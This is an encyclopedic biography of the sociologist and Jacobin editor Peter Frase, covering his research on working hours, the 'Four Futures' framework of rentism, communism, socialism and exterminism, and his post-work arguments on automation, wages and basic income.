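# Peter Frase: sociologist, Jacobin editor and writer on automation and post-capitalism

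## From graduate sociology to Jacobin's editorial board

Peter Frase is an American writer on work, automation and what might come after capitalism. He trained as a sociologist at the City University of New York (CUNY) but left before finishing his doctorate. He found readers through a blog and Jacobin, a socialist magazine that he wrote for from its first issue and later helped edit. The left-wing publisher Verso published his book *Four Futures: Life After Capitalism* in 2016, in conjunction with Jacobin.

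Frase writes mostly about wage labour, the work people do for an employer in exchange for pay, which most of them depend on to live. Post-capitalism means any social order that might follow one based on private ownership of production and wage labour, not necessarily a better one. Frase supports post-work politics, the view that the left should aim to reduce paid work and people's dependence on it, not only to improve jobs. In *On the Politics of Basic Income* (2018), he aligned himself with the post-work theorists Kathi Weeks and André Gorz. Their opponents on the left defend the dignity of labour and want better work rather than less of it.

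### Chicago, CUNY and the study of working hours

Frase grew up in Minnesota, left in 1998 and studied as an undergraduate at the University of Chicago. He then enrolled at the CUNY Graduate Center in New York, hoping to become a Marxist theorist, as Evan R. Goldstein reported in The Chronicle Review's *The New Intellectuals* (2016). His research there was much more statistical than that ambition suggests. His adviser was Janet Gornick, a scholar of working time and family policy. By February 2011 he also held a predoctoral fellowship at the Luxembourg Income Study (LIS), a data centre that harmonises household surveys so that researchers can compare countries. LIS's *Our Other Members* (2011) names him as the fellowship's first recipient.

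In 2013, Frase and Gornick published *The Time Divide in Cross-National Perspective* in the journal *Social Forces*. The sociologists Jerry Jacobs and Kathleen Gerson had claimed that in the United States and other rich countries, highly educated professionals work the longest weeks. Frase and Gornick examined whether the pattern held more widely, using LIS surveys from around 2000 for 17 countries, including Mexico, Russia and Hungary as well as the United States and much of western Europe. They limited the sample to civilians aged 25 to 54 who worked outside agriculture. They measured usual weekly hours rather than annual totals, which also depend on holidays and leave, because they were interested in the time people have free each week for looking after children or taking part in civic life.

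They ran 34 regressions, one for men and one for women in each country, to predict employed people's hours from their education, controlling for age, children, homeownership, other household income and whether older people lived in the home. They then compared the adjusted averages with six national measures: GDP per head, the average tax rate on wages, earnings inequality in the top half of the distribution, earnings inequality in the bottom half, the share of workers under union agreements, and the normal working week, usually the point at which overtime pay begins.

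The American pattern, in which highly educated men and women work longer hours than the less educated, held in nine of the 17 countries. In the United States, highly educated men worked 3.7 hours a week more than men with little education, a gap of nearly 9 percent. In Mexico, Hungary, Russia, Greece and Italy, the less educated worked longer. In Ireland, Spain and Israel, the American pattern held for women but was reversed for men. Most of the variation across countries came from the less educated. The standard deviation of their average hours was 3.7 for men and 5.8 for women, compared with 2.9 for highly educated workers of either sex. The gap therefore appears in rich countries because the less educated work fewer hours there, not because the highly educated work more.

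The link between national wealth and short hours was strongest among the workers with the lowest earnings, which fits poorly with the textbook account that people take more leisure as their pay rises. Hours were also shorter where unions covered more workers and where the normal working week was shorter. Higher taxes on wages went with longer hours, which contradicts the economist Edward Prescott's explanation of why Europeans work less than Americans.

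These national comparisons are limited because they cover 17 countries at a single moment and consider one national measure at a time. Union coverage in the sample was lower in the richer countries, so the effects of unions and of wealth are hard to separate. Legal thresholds also limit working hours only loosely, since men reported working longer than the normal week everywhere except Switzerland. Frase and Gornick presented the regressions as suggestive and did not claim to have shown causes.

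Still, the article bears directly on his politics. Economists often explain working hours by how much people prefer leisure to income. If law and union contracts also shape hours, a movement can fight for a shorter week. Frase was already describing himself as a shorter-hours advocate in an August 2011 blog post, *Working Time and Feminism*, where he credited Gornick with persuading him that the subject was inseparable from gender equality. The post is mostly about a problem for his own side. Because women still do most of the unpaid cooking, cleaning and care, they will probably take up shorter hours more than men if these become easier to get, and employers may start to favour men as the ones who will stay late. Sweden gave couples 480 days of paid parental leave and reserved 60 of them for fathers, yet women took 75 percent of the total. Frase said he would support paying fathers more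 on leave than they earned at work, if necessary. He reused the post's title for his back-page editorial in Jacobin's Winter 2012 issue.

Frase also used LIS data in political arguments. Seth Ackerman, a Jacobin colleague, had argued that New Labour's record in Britain refuted the strategy of freeing markets first and redistributing the gains afterwards. Frase replied by calculating the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, for incomes before and after taxes and cash benefits. Before taxes and benefits, inequality rose about as steeply in Germany as in Britain, and by 2005 the two countries were almost level. After taxes and benefits, inequality rose in Britain but stayed flat in Germany. Frase concluded that the strategy was not economically impossible and that its prospects depended on politics, such as the strength of the German labour movement. His charts support the economic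 claim but do not test the political one, which rests on his reading of history.

### Leaving the university

Frase told Goldstein that he had grown tired of "having to write articles no one else would read" to satisfy peer reviewers. The blog reached people in other countries and gave him more satisfaction. The Chronicle Review reported that he left his doctoral program after seven years.

The year he left graduate school is harder to settle because his published biographies conflict. The contributors' notes in Jacobin's Winter 2012 issue list him as a PhD student. In February 2014 the political theorist Corey Robin, in *Look Who Nick Kristof's Saving Now*, still included him among his favourite writers at "the graduate level", though that is weak evidence of enrolment. He had left by November 2016, when Goldstein's article appeared. Yet Verso's undated author page, *Peter Frase*, lists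 him as a doctoral candidate, and as late as September 2020 the Barcelona cultural centre CCCB described him on its *Peter Frase* page as "currently completing a PhD".

These later notes are almost certainly old copy that nobody updated. Frase's own website, in a version from July 2018 or later, describes him as "a lapsed academic sociologist" and offers quantitative analysis help to academic and advocacy clients, by the hour or by the project. That fits Goldstein's 2016 report that Frase made most of his living as a statistical analyst. So he left between the winter of 2011–12 and November 2016, probably later in that period if Robin had his status right. The year he enrolled would narrow the range, but it remains unknown.

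### Jacobin and the Democratic Socialists of America

Bhaskar Sunkara conceived Jacobin in the summer of 2010, when he was 21 and a student at George Washington University. He launched it online that September and published the first print issue at the start of 2011, on an annual budget of $240. In *Project Jacobin*, a 2014 interview with New Left Review, he said he wanted a magazine that was uncompromisingly socialist without being Leninist, and that someone new to the left could read without a glossary. Jacobin had slightly over 7,000 subscribers at the time of the interview and now reports 75,000.

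Sunkara knew Frase through the Democratic Socialists of America (DSA), which works through local chapters and is not a political party. Mid-Hudson Valley DSA's *We have a world to win* describes the DSA as the largest socialist organisation in the United States, with over 80,000 members. Before Jacobin, Sunkara edited The Activist, the blog of the DSA's youth section, and many of Jacobin's first writers came from that circle.

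Sunkara founded Jacobin, according to both Ackerman and Frase, although CCCB's biography calls Frase its "editor and founder." Ackerman, interviewed by Marc Saint-Upéry in *Ser socialista en Estados Unidos* (2013), said that Sunkara had the idea, took the initiative and then contacted Frase, the economist Mike Beggs and Ackerman himself. Frase recalls that when Sunkara emailed him, he "didn't think Jacobin was going to go anywhere" but liked Sunkara. On his website, Frase claims only a seat on the editorial board. In 2022 Sunkara told the podcaster Doug Lain that his politics had been shaped, before the magazine existed, by the small group around the DSA's youth section, which included Frase.

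Frase's standing at Jacobin rose quickly. In July 2011 Sunkara called him "my consigliere of sorts" in a post, *Peter Frase's Surplus Labor*, celebrating the sudden success of "Anti-Star Trek", a piece from Frase's blog about a society that has abundance but keeps its class system. By the Winter 2012 issue, which carried Frase's essay "Four Futures", the masthead named four editors: Sunkara, Ackerman, Frase and Beggs. A masthead from about 2018 lists Frase on a six-person editorial board, while others ran the magazine day to day. His Jacobin author page still puts him on the board, but the current masthead does not list him among its editors, staff writers or columnists. It is unclear whether he has formally left, or when.

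Sunkara's post also advertised Frase's essay in the new print issue, *An Imagined Community*, about that year's protests in Wisconsin against Governor Scott Walker's attack on public-sector unions. The essay belongs to the Summer 2011 issue, although the web version is dated November 2012. Frase begins with the "pride, shame and jealousy" he felt as a Midwesterner watching the neighbouring state, then turns to what he regards as the central problem of the left since the 1960s. He argues that the left has sophisticated critiques of capitalism and plenty of models for a better society, but lacks an organised mass of people able to bring about the change. Marxists once expected the industrial working class to fill that role, and Frase uses theories of nationalism to ask how another collective identity might form. *Response to Peter Frase on identity politics* (2014), on the blog The Charnel-House,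 called him "the brains of the bunch" at Jacobin and recommended "Four Futures", but judged the Wisconsin essay, with its claim that all politics are identity politics, far weaker.

He also wrote for The New Inquiry and In These Times, an older magazine of the labour left. The New Inquiry's *Peter Frase* page lists "Phantom Tollbooths" (April 2012), on intellectual property, "Sowing Scarcity" (December 2012) and "The Future Bubble" (March 2015). His articles for In These Times covered the meaning of work, whether socialists should endorse Bernie Sanders for the 2020 election, and a book about Walmart as a model of economic planning. According to his biography there, he was also vice chair of the DSA's Hudson Valley chapter, but it doesn't give the years.

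### The debt to Moishe Postone

Moishe Postone (1942–2018) taught at the University of Chicago while Frase was an undergraduate there, but Frase never took his classes. Years later, on a winter holiday, Frase read Postone's main book, *Time, Labor, and Social Domination*, and says he "broke [his] head against" it. Judging from the dates he gives, this was before 2008, and so before Jacobin.

In a tribute of March 2018, Frase summarised Postone's view that Marx wanted to abolish labour "as we know it", along with a society in which labour, and the value placed on it, regulate people's lives. On this view, Marx did not aim to glorify labour or to secure workers the full value of their product. Postone thought that a more common reading mistook Marx's target. It holds that the trouble with capitalism is exploitation, in which workers produce more value than they receive in wages and owners keep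 the difference, which socialism would return. It also honours labour as the source of wealth and the mark of the deserving class. A factory whose workers own it and share all its earnings would satisfy that reading, but Postone's main problem would remain, because the workers would still have to sell what they make in order to live and would still have to work by the clock.

Frase admits he rarely cites Postone, but says the book explained something he "*already* knew, but didn't yet understand", and that he has Postone in his "bones". The evidence for the influence is mostly his own testimony, along with how well the influence fits his later writing.

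Frase's first Jacobin essay, *Resenting Hipsters* (2011), begins with a friend, an unemployed artist whom readers abused online after an article about "hipsters" on food stamps. One of the angriest commenters had spent two years looking for work, was in constant pain, and took pride in never having asked for public help. Frase asked why someone in her position would demand that others suffer too, rather than ask for something better for herself. He blamed the work ethic, particularly producerism, the belief that wealth should go to those who do productive labour. Producerists are hostile to both idle elites and the idle poor, which is why the belief appears on both the right and the left.

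Frase argues that "work" has come to mean whatever people do for wages, rather than any particular kind of useful activity. Pay does not reflect usefulness either, he says. Fruit pickers are lucky to earn the minimum wage, while bankers make millions from derivatives that helped wreck the financial system. Much valuable activity, from raising children to writing open-source software, is unpaid. Since nobody can cleanly separate productive from unproductive activity, Frase concludes, everyone is already contributing to society and deserves the means to a decent life. He proposes a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without a means test or a duty to work.

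The argument is weakest on pay. Frase writes that wages sometimes seem to be almost "the exact inverse of the social utility of work", and he supports this with well-chosen examples but no measure of social utility. His conclusion also contains a tension. If people deserve an income because they all contribute, then contribution is still the test, and Frase himself says that he is rebuilding "the old producerist dogma in a new way". A few lines later he gives a different reason, that some things are due to people "simply by virtue of their humanity". Only this second reason covers somebody who contributes nothing, and it is closer to Postone.

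## Artificial scarcity: from a Star Trek blog post to Four Futures

In *To Boringly Go* (2018), Frase wrote that he owed his book, and much of his public reputation, to a blog post about Star Trek. He published the post, *Anti-Star Trek*, on 14 December 2010. It starts from the later television series, in which nobody uses money or has to work, and everyone can have what they need. This is possible because of the replicator, which copies any object without human labour, and an apparently unlimited supply of energy. Frase kept both inventions but changed the society around them. He asked how a system based on "money, profit, and class power" could survive if goods cost nothing to make.

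His answer was patents and copyrights. He borrowed an example from the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine, in which someone who makes a cup of coffee may drink it or sell it but has no automatic right to tell the buyer how to drink it. Intellectual property gives its owner that kind of control over other people's copies. In Frase's imagined world, a household has to license its replicator from a company and may not copy the machine for a neighbour. Each time the household makes something, it also pays whoever owns the pattern, so Captain Picard pays every time he orders "tea, Earl Grey, hot". Anyone who copies without paying becomes an outlaw, like someone sharing music files. This is artificial scarcity, in which law or ownership makes a good scarce although people could copy or make it at almost no cost.

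### Jobs, buyers and the missing 40

People who owe fees need to earn money, but replicators already do the physical production. Frase thought four kinds of paid work would remain. Creators would design new things to copy, but each design could be copied endlessly, and firms could pick the best ideas from the many people who create without pay. Lawyers would fight over infringement until firms automated the filing of lawsuits. Marketers would compete for customers who lacked the money and time for the growing number of things to replicate, though data mining and artificial intelligence might do part of that job. The rest would do guard labour, a term Frase took from the economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev for work that protects property and enforces claims instead of producing goods. Policing what people copy at home would require much of this work, but Frase expected robots to do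 some of it.

Firms could also get work done for free by turning it into a game. The computer scientist Luis von Ahn had already designed a game in which players identified objects in photographs, supplying data for image searches.

The list leaves out personal services. In 2012 a commenter, citing a 1945 story by George O. Smith, pointed out that no replicator can treat appendicitis. When Frase reworked the post as an essay, he included servants, but only as a status symbol for the rich.

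He concluded that too few people would earn enough to pay the fees on which profits depend. To illustrate how this could happen with invented numbers, suppose households pay licence owners 100 in a year, and the owners pay back 60 in wages to designers, lawyers, marketers and guards. Households can now afford only 60, and the owners have the other 40. If the owners spend all of it on one another's licences, total sales stay at 100, although households are poorer. If they spend it on servants, the money returns to households, who can pay 100 again. Sales fall only if the owners leave some of the money unspent. If they spend only 20 of the 40, sales drop to 80 the next year and, in the same proportions, to 64 the year after.

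Frase's argument therefore depends on owners not spending all they receive, but he never explained in the post why they wouldn't. He came closer to explaining this in the later essay, where he remarked that nobody can spend a billion dollars on themselves. But he also supposed there that owners would need one another's licences, since a person who owns the pattern for an apple cannot live on apples alone, and that they might hire large numbers of servants. Both would keep money circulating, so his premises support a prediction of mass poverty more strongly than one of a permanent slump.

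Frase thought the owners could rescue the system by letting the state tax their profits and give the money to consumers, as a guaranteed income or as pay for pointless work. But he expected a collective action problem, in which each owner would try to leave the cost to the others. Suppose the example has ten owners of equal size. A tax of 2 on each would put the idle 20 back in households' hands and keep sales at 100. An owner who dodges the tax keeps 2, but the resulting loss of sales is spread across all ten and costs the dodger only 0.2, so every owner is tempted to dodge. Because a tax is compulsory, however, owners who cannot escape it alone may prefer that everyone pays, so the problem arises mainly where they can win exemptions or hide their profits. Frase also thought owners would resist the inflation caused by printing money for workers, and that consumer debt would only postpone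 the crisis.

### From the post to a grid of four

Frase reused much of the post, often word for word, in "Four Futures", an essay that Jacobin put online in December 2011 and printed in its fifth issue, Winter 2012. He wrote it while Occupy Wall Street was in the news. He began by arguing that capitalism is certain to end, probably before long, because no social system has lasted forever and capitalism is more precarious and volatile than most earlier ones.

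Frase now called the world of licence fees "rentism", a future of abundance with hierarchy in which owners live on fees for the use of patents, copyrights and other property. He counted it as post-capitalist because, like Marx, he defined capitalism by production through wage labour, and these owners need hardly any workers to collect their fees.

Rentism was one of four outcomes. Frase assumed in all of them that machines could do all the necessary work, though economists dispute how fast automation is advancing. He then asked whether energy and raw materials would be plentiful or scarce, and whether people would share wealth as equals or an elite would control it.

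| | Equality | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| **Abundance** | Communism | Rentism |
| **Scarcity** | Socialism | Exterminism |

Before he turned the essay into a book, Frase collected signs of present-day rentism on his blog. In *Porno for Pirates* (2013) he described Prenda Law, a group of lawyers who accused many people of illegally downloading a single pornographic film and offered to settle for slightly less than the cheapest legal defence would cost. This resembles the mass-produced lawsuits he had imagined in 2010, although a federal judge in California ruled against the lawyers and referred them to prosecutors.

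In another post from 2013, Frase discussed a change in US national statistics. The Bureau of Economic Analysis had decided to count research and creative works as investment, and to value creative works by their expected royalties. Frase pointed out that stricter copyright enforcement would then raise the measured value of these assets, and their owners could present themselves as important contributors to economic growth.

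Frase had larger figures by 2016, when his book estimated that industries intensive in intellectual property make up 39 percent of GDP in Europe and 35 percent in the United States, as cited in Szetela's (2020) review for *Cultural Logic*. Those shares cover everything the industries produce, so they are a poor measure of income from fees alone. The reviewer for *New Politics* nevertheless thought Frase had understated the case. The reviewer counted the rents that platforms such as Uber and Airbnb collect, and argued that rentism already dominates the American economy and does not belong among the futures.

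### One example from each future

Frase uses "communism" to mean Marx's principle of "from each according to his ability, to each according to his needs", not the Communist states of the twentieth century. In this future, nobody lacks material goods, but esteem is still scarce. His example is Cory Doctorow's novel *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*, whose characters compete for Whuffie, a score that measures other people's goodwill towards them. A high score brings authority over shared projects, such as running a Disney theme park, and popular people can use their status to become more popular. Frase hopes for many separate status hierarchies, so that fame as a musician would not give someone influence in politics.

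The literary scholar Anthony Galluzzo disliked this picture. In his 2017 review of *Four Futures* for *boundary 2*, he compared it to "Nosedive", an episode of *Black Mirror* in which online ratings determine who gets housing, credit and jobs. In Frase's communism, however, a low score should not deprive anyone of food or shelter. Frase himself has called Doctorow's reputation economies "semi-dystopian". He explained in *To Boringly Go* that he used them because he faced the same difficulty as Star Trek's writers, who had little to write about because the show's creator wanted a society without conflict.

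In his 2017 review for Commonweal, the law professor Frank Pasquale raised the harder problem that no machine can replicate the best places to live in a city. Frase concedes that not everybody can live on the beach, according to The New Inquiry's *The End Is Always Near*, but his communism has no state or prices to decide who does. Reputation is the obvious substitute, but then status would give people better access to material goods after all.

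Frase's example of rentism is still the fee for a cup of tea. Pasquale thought Frase should have taken the defence of such fees more seriously. He argued that copyright lets people with no capital turn their labour into lasting wealth, and that patents assure investors they can recover their money even when a product is easy to copy. Both points concern the cost of the first copy, which Frase tends to pass over. In Mark Karlin's interview *Futures Shaped by Automation and Catastrophe*, for the news site Truthout, Frase complained about high prices for drugs that "cost virtually nothing to produce". That may be true of each additional pill, but not of the research and trials behind the first one. His remark that many people create without pay is a reasonable answer for music or software, but much less convincing for medicine.

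Under socialism machines still do the work, but resources are scarce, so people have to plan what they consume. Frase thinks they could use markets to do this. One of his examples in the book is LA Express Park, a Los Angeles scheme that adjusts parking prices to computer-measured supply and demand. PopMatters' *Pondering Life Post-Capitalism in 'Four Futures'* explains that this counts as planning because the authorities impose the prices to spread drivers more evenly across the spaces, even though the prices look like those of a free market. "Four Futures" makes the same point about carbon trading, where firms buy and sell permits but a political decision fixes the total.

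Parking prices also have a drawback in an unequal city, because they push out poorer drivers first. Frase's version of socialism would address this by giving everyone an allowance of energy and resources as a human right. People could trade one kind of permit for another, but nobody would have to sell their labour to get one. There would still be conflicts between regions and generations, and between people who want to protect the environment and people who want to consume more now.

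Exterminism, a name Frase took from the historian E. P. Thompson, is a future of scarcity with hierarchy, in which the rich no longer need the poor as workers and abandon or kill them. The book contrasts two popular stories. In *The Hunger Games*, the rulers depend on the labour of the poor districts, so the districts have some power to rebel. In the film *Elysium*, the rich live in space, served by machines, and leave everyone else on a ruined Earth.

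The loss of that power is central to the argument. Owners have historically made concessions because they needed workers. Once they don't, they could still buy off the poor, but Frase thinks this would reduce their own comfort and invite further demands. They could retreat behind walls and drones, but they would still fear the people outside, and killing those people would end that fear. Frase is persuasive about why the poor would become vulnerable, but he does less to show that rulers would prefer mass killing to sharing or to permanent guards. He takes only a few sentences to reject both alternatives as unstable.

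*Four possible futures*, on e-flux Conversations, excerpts a review by the legal scholar Jedediah Purdy, who saw both the strength and the weakness of Frase's method in this chapter. Purdy thought exterminism was in a sense already here, and pointed to drone assassinations and to the black neighbourhoods that American cities abandoned when industry declined.

### Why Frase does not call these forecasts

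Frase describes his approach as social science fiction. He explained the reasoning in *Social Science Fiction* (2010), six days before "Anti-Star Trek". Historians and social scientists start from records of particular events and work back to the large forces behind them. Frase called the reverse a theory of posterity, which starts from forces at work today and works forward to particular events they might produce. He compared a fictional world to one prediction from a fitted statistical model. The prediction depends on both the model's fixed parameters and random variation between cases. A story can therefore help readers understand a force even if its events are unlikely to happen.

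Frase criticizes futurists who predict events directly. In the book's introduction, which Verso excerpted as *What can Star Wars and Star Trek really tell us about the future?* (2016), his example is Ray Kurzweil, who confidently predicted when computers would reach humanlike intelligence. Frase argues that such forecasts hide the uncertainty of the future and can make readers passive. According to Lucas Spiro's *Book Review* for the online magazine The Arts Fuse, Frase wanted his own book to be "self-preventing", a warning that would help people avoid what it described.

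His 2010 post also contains a caution that he later set aside. He took from the novelist Charles Stross the idea that technologies follow an S-shaped curve. Maximum travel speeds rose fastest between about 1920 and 1950 and levelled off after 1970, but science fiction writers extended the steep part of the curve and imagined flying cars. In "Four Futures", Frase extended automation until the economy needed no human labour. He defended the four societies as "ideal types", deliberately simplified like the purely capitalist society Marx analysed in *Capital*. This defence works well enough for comparing the futures, but it gives readers no way to judge how close any of them is.

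Galluzzo thought the method let Frase avoid those questions. He pointed out that Frase treats 3D printers as early replicators, although a printer only shapes material that someone has to supply, and that full automation would require far more energy and raw materials. This is a serious objection to Frase's communist and rentist futures, which both assume abundance. It has less force against the other two, where he starts from the possibility that these inputs run short.

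### Praise, and the missing route

Purdy and Pasquale both valued the book as an aid to political imagination. Purdy called it "an exercise in public thinking as a political act", in a passage quoted on Verso's *Four Futures* page, and thought even "a somewhat hysterical dystopia" deserved attention. Pasquale found it entertaining and deep, and most compelling on scarcity, but noted that it doesn't explain how to build the institutions a humane future would need.

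The reviewer for PopMatters was harsher, finding the four societies too briefly sketched and complaining that the chapters wander into narrower debates. The reviewer also accused Frase of using Marx's refusal to write recipes for the "cook-shops of the future" as an excuse not to explain how anyone would reach these societies. Szetela observed that Frase supports campaigns for a basic income and shorter working days but hardly examines the struggles that might lead to socialism or communism. He suggested reading the book alongside the sociologist Erik Olin Wright's *How to Be an Anticapitalist in the Twenty-First Century*.

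As The New Inquiry noted, exterminism feels the most familiar of the four futures, because Frase can illustrate it with gated communities, prisons and drones. He has to rely more on fiction for the better futures.

When Karlin asked Frase how he would bring about socialism, Frase described democratic planning but not how to get there. At the end of the interview, he said that none of the futures is destiny and that all of them already exist in some ways, so the question is how to get more of the ones people want. He had earlier given Wikipedia as an example of work that people do because they want to. Together, these remarks suggest a strategy of extending the parts of a better society that already exist. But Frase also told Karlin that communism requires the owning class's property to become common property, a step that writing an encyclopedia does not require.

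### Later returns to the book

Frase took up the subject again in March 2020 with *The Rise of the Party of Death*, a Jacobin article that RealClearPolicy excerpted. The president of the St. Louis Federal Reserve had warned of 30 percent unemployment, and Frase doubted that life would ever return to what had passed for normal before the pandemic. He called for a "disaster socialism" that would use the crisis to win structural change. He also warned of a "Party of Death" within the ruling class, centred on the Republican Party but not confined to it.

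Spiro updated his review in response and read the article as Frase recognising exterminism as it happened. Spiro's main complaint was that Donald Trump wanted to restart the economy despite the danger to people's lives. This fits the original idea only partly, because a government that risks workers' lives to get them back to work still needs them, whereas exterminism begins when the rich no longer need workers.

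On 6 December 2022, the University of Pennsylvania hosted an online conversation between Frase and M. Edith Sklaroff about what the book had got right and what needed updating. The organisers' announcement, *Capitalism / Socialism / Democracy* (2022), suggests that much of the book had proved "largely prescient". The university released the recording two weeks later (*Video Now Available*, 2022).

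On 23 May 2025, the podcast Left Anchor looked back at the essay in an episode called *Four Futures Revisited*, which it released in full to non-subscribers that July. The hosts, the journalist Ryan Cooper and an academic who calls himself Alexi the Greek, asked how Frase's "predictions" had fared, given rising temperatures, green energy and artificial intelligence. Frase does not seem to have taken part, as the podcast's episode list names guests for several other episodes from that spring but none for this one.

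## Wages, machines and the case for less work

Frase assumes in all four of his futures that machines can do the necessary work. In his shorter pieces, he considers when an employer would choose to install them in the first place. In *Egyptian Lingerie and the Robot Future* (2015), he wrote that a boss will prefer a machine to the extent that it is cheaper than the worker, or more convenient and easier to control. So workers who win higher pay or more say over their conditions make it more likely that a machine will take over their jobs.

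Opponents of the Fight for 15, a campaign for higher pay in fast food and other low-wage work, warn that raising wages will lead employers to replace workers with machines. Frase treats this as a reason to support the campaign. He thinks it is welcome when workers' demands force employers to produce with less labour, as long as the benefits go to everyone and not to a small class of robot owners.

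### An example at the checkout

In a July 2011 post called "Cheap Labor and the Great Stagnation", Frase imagined a self-checkout machine that costs a supermarket $10 an hour over its lifetime. A manager who pays cashiers $8 has no reason to buy it, but one who pays $12 does, and manufacturers then have more reason to develop such machines.

Suppose a chain employs 100 cashiers at $10 an hour, 40 hours a week each, and a machine that replaces one cashier costs the equivalent of $12 an hour. At that wage, the chain buys no machines. If the wage rises to $15, each machine saves the chain $3 an hour. If machines can run 40 of the 100 checkouts, the 60 cashiers who keep their jobs gain a total of $300 an hour, and the 40 who are replaced lose a total of $400 an hour.

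The chain is also worse off. Its checkouts used to cost $1,000 an hour and now cost $1,380, including $480 for machines. That is less than the $1,500 it would pay without the machines, but it leaves no new profit to share with the people it dismissed. The main gain is free time for 40 people, which is worth little to them if they have no income.

If the chain instead divided the remaining work among all 100 cashiers, each would work 24 hours a week and earn $360, compared with $400 for 40 hours before. Paying each cashier another $40 a week would restore their old income and leave them with 16 more free hours. Somebody would have to fund that payment, and the chain would have to agree to employ more people than it needs.

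In *Guards, Workers, Machines* (2014), Frase wrote that a higher minimum wage gives employers an incentive to save labour, but that people also need shorter hours and an income that doesn't depend on a job. He was more provocative in April 2016, after the journalist Dylan Matthews reported that left-leaning Democratic economists feared a $15 minimum wage might go too far. Frase replied that the policy "*should* be dangerous". He argued that it would be good if it helped a McDonald's worker to survive, and that if it eliminated some fast-food jobs, the country would have to consider how to give people a decent living without finding each of them a job. He hoped this would lead to shorter hours and a basic income, but a minimum-wage law brings about neither, and workers who are dismissed bear the loss in the meantime.

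Frase's 2015 Jacobin editorial *Ours to Master* describes workers who did win a share of the gains from automation. When containers and automation began reducing the need for West Coast dockworkers in the 1960s, employers guaranteed them a level of pay even if there was not enough work for them all. Frase admitted that the terms were far from ideal and that few other workers can shut down a large part of the economy. The union has also suffered defeats since. He concluded that most people could win a share only through the state.

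### Workers treated as machines

Frase says he is most afraid that machines will *not* replace all human labour. If people are cheap and obedient enough, an employer can treat the worker "as if she *were* a machine" and save the cost of buying one.

Frase took his example from a New Yorker article by Peter Hessler about Chinese businesspeople in Egypt. One, a lingerie merchant called Lin Xianfei, said gender inequality was Egypt's biggest problem, for commercial reasons. Local women did little paid work, usually gave it up when they married, and could not live in factory dormitories as young women did in China, so factories could not run around the clock. Hessler wrote that Chinese bosses had first hired young women because they could pay them less and control them more easily, and that the women turned out to be "more motivated". Frase thought this motivation was simply another result of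 their weak position.

Another industrialist, whose female employees would work only in the daytime, planned to install more machinery to get the most out of a short day. Frase pointed out that machinery and a short working day are what the post-work left wants. The case is awkward for him because custom kept these women at home and they had not won their short hours by organising. He addressed this by saying that women and men should both be able to refuse work, paid or unpaid.

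Twelve days later, in "Robot Redux", Frase found a better example in a New York Times report on Amazon's offices, where one employee said that a good worker becomes "an Amabot".

### Against jobs, for full employment

In *Stop Digging* (2011), Frase argued that the left's usual demand for more jobs looks odd if many jobs are not worth keeping. By his count, 20 million Americans were looking for full-time work without success at the time. He argued that most of them needed money more than a place to be told what to do. He answered the claim that a job gives people self-respect by saying that society has taught them to find it there.

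He accepted that some useful work gets done only if somebody is paid to do it, but doubted that there was enough of it to employ 20 million people. Bridge repair is temporary, and most "green jobs" are old jobs in a greener form. Frase also wanted to abolish many existing jobs in the military, finance and prisons, and warned that a left devoted to job creation could not easily defend reforms that destroy jobs. He called instead for a shorter working week, better unemployment benefits and eventually a guaranteed income. He did not estimate how much useful work was going undone, though, and care for children and the elderly might have employed a great many people.

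Jacobin's *For Jobs and Freedom* (2011) raised the political objection that workers care most about jobs when jobs are scarce, so only a permanent abundance of paid work could make them receptive to a politics of working less. Frase largely agreed in a follow-up post, "Against Jobs, For Full Employment". He called full employment "of paramount importance" because people who can easily find another job can refuse long hours or quit. He cited the economist Michał Kalecki, who argued in the 1940s that business leaders dislike lasting full employment, even when it raises profits, because the threat of dismissal becomes ineffective.

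Frase argued that full employment only means that employers want at least as many workers as are looking for jobs. If 110 people want 100 jobs, the government can create ten more jobs, or ten people can stop looking because they can afford to. He gave the example of Americans who stayed in jobs only to keep their health insurance. A national health service would let them leave and open their jobs to the unemployed. In *Post-Work* (2013), he distinguished people who choose to leave work in this way from those who get by on small benefits, charity and hustling because they cannot find work.

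This answers the charge that he was indifferent to unemployment, but it doesn't explain who would win these reforms while unemployment was high. His theory of automation makes the problem harder, because it holds that a shortage of workers raises wages, higher wages lead employers to automate, and automation ends the shortage. Working hours would have to keep falling for workers to keep their bargaining power.

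### How many people want to work less?

In *The Politics of Getting a Life* (2012), Frase observed that Americans were working both too little and too much. About 15 million people could not find a job or as much work as they wanted, while up to two thirds of workers said they would like shorter hours "even if doing so would require a loss of income".

There is clearly some unmet demand for shorter hours, but that last figure needs care because estimates depend heavily on the survey question. A month earlier, in a post on overemployment, Frase had cited a similar result from the sociologist Jeremy Reynolds, more than two thirds, and noted that Reynolds's question did not mention a cut in pay. The US government's Current Population Survey, which does give people the option of fewer hours for less income, found that only about 7 percent wanted it. Estimates from eight other studies ranged from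 14 to about 70 percent.

Frase thought even the surveys understated the desire for shorter hours, because working conditions shape what people say they want. Employees stay late to impress their managers. They would all be happier if everyone went home earlier, but nobody wants to leave first. American employers also pay for health insurance per employee, so longer hours cost them less than new hires. That would deter the supermarket chain from dividing 60 jobs among 100 people. Frase proposed union contracts and strict overtime laws, which let workers change their hours together.

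### The dignity of work

Reihan Salam, a writer at the conservative National Review, answered the supermarket example by defending the cashier's job. The work might be dull, he wrote, but a young parent could take pride in supporting a child with a wage that somebody pays voluntarily. Frase replied that the parent already contributes by looking after the child, which takes more skill than bagging groceries. He asked whether Salam would rather bag groceries than collect unemployment benefit if he lost his own job.

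Alex Gourevitch, one of Frase's more serious critics on the left, had praised the discipline that work requires. In *Workin' It* (2014), Frase responded by separating three meanings of "work": activity that society needs, activity that people do for pay, and activity that takes discipline and patience. Teaching is all three, while amateur photography may take great discipline even though nobody needs it or pays for it. Frase wanted to reduce only work done for wages, so he could agree with Gourevitch about the value of discipline.

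The distinction is less useful against Seth Ackerman, Frase's fellow editor at Jacobin. Ackerman also wanted shorter hours, but thought everyone should share the duty to work, because people resent those who escape it. Frase answered that workers need a right to leave the labour market altogether, since otherwise nobody has to ask whether a job should exist. He hoped to change people's ideas about what counts as work. But Ackerman's claim was about how people react, and Frase's own essay on hipsters and food stamps had begun with someone who felt that resentment.

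### If robots are coming, why is productivity growing so slowly?

The journalists Doug Henwood and Matt Yglesias doubted that robots were taking jobs. If robots were taking jobs, labour productivity (the amount produced per hour of work) should have been rising quickly, but it was growing unusually slowly compared with the mid and late twentieth century.

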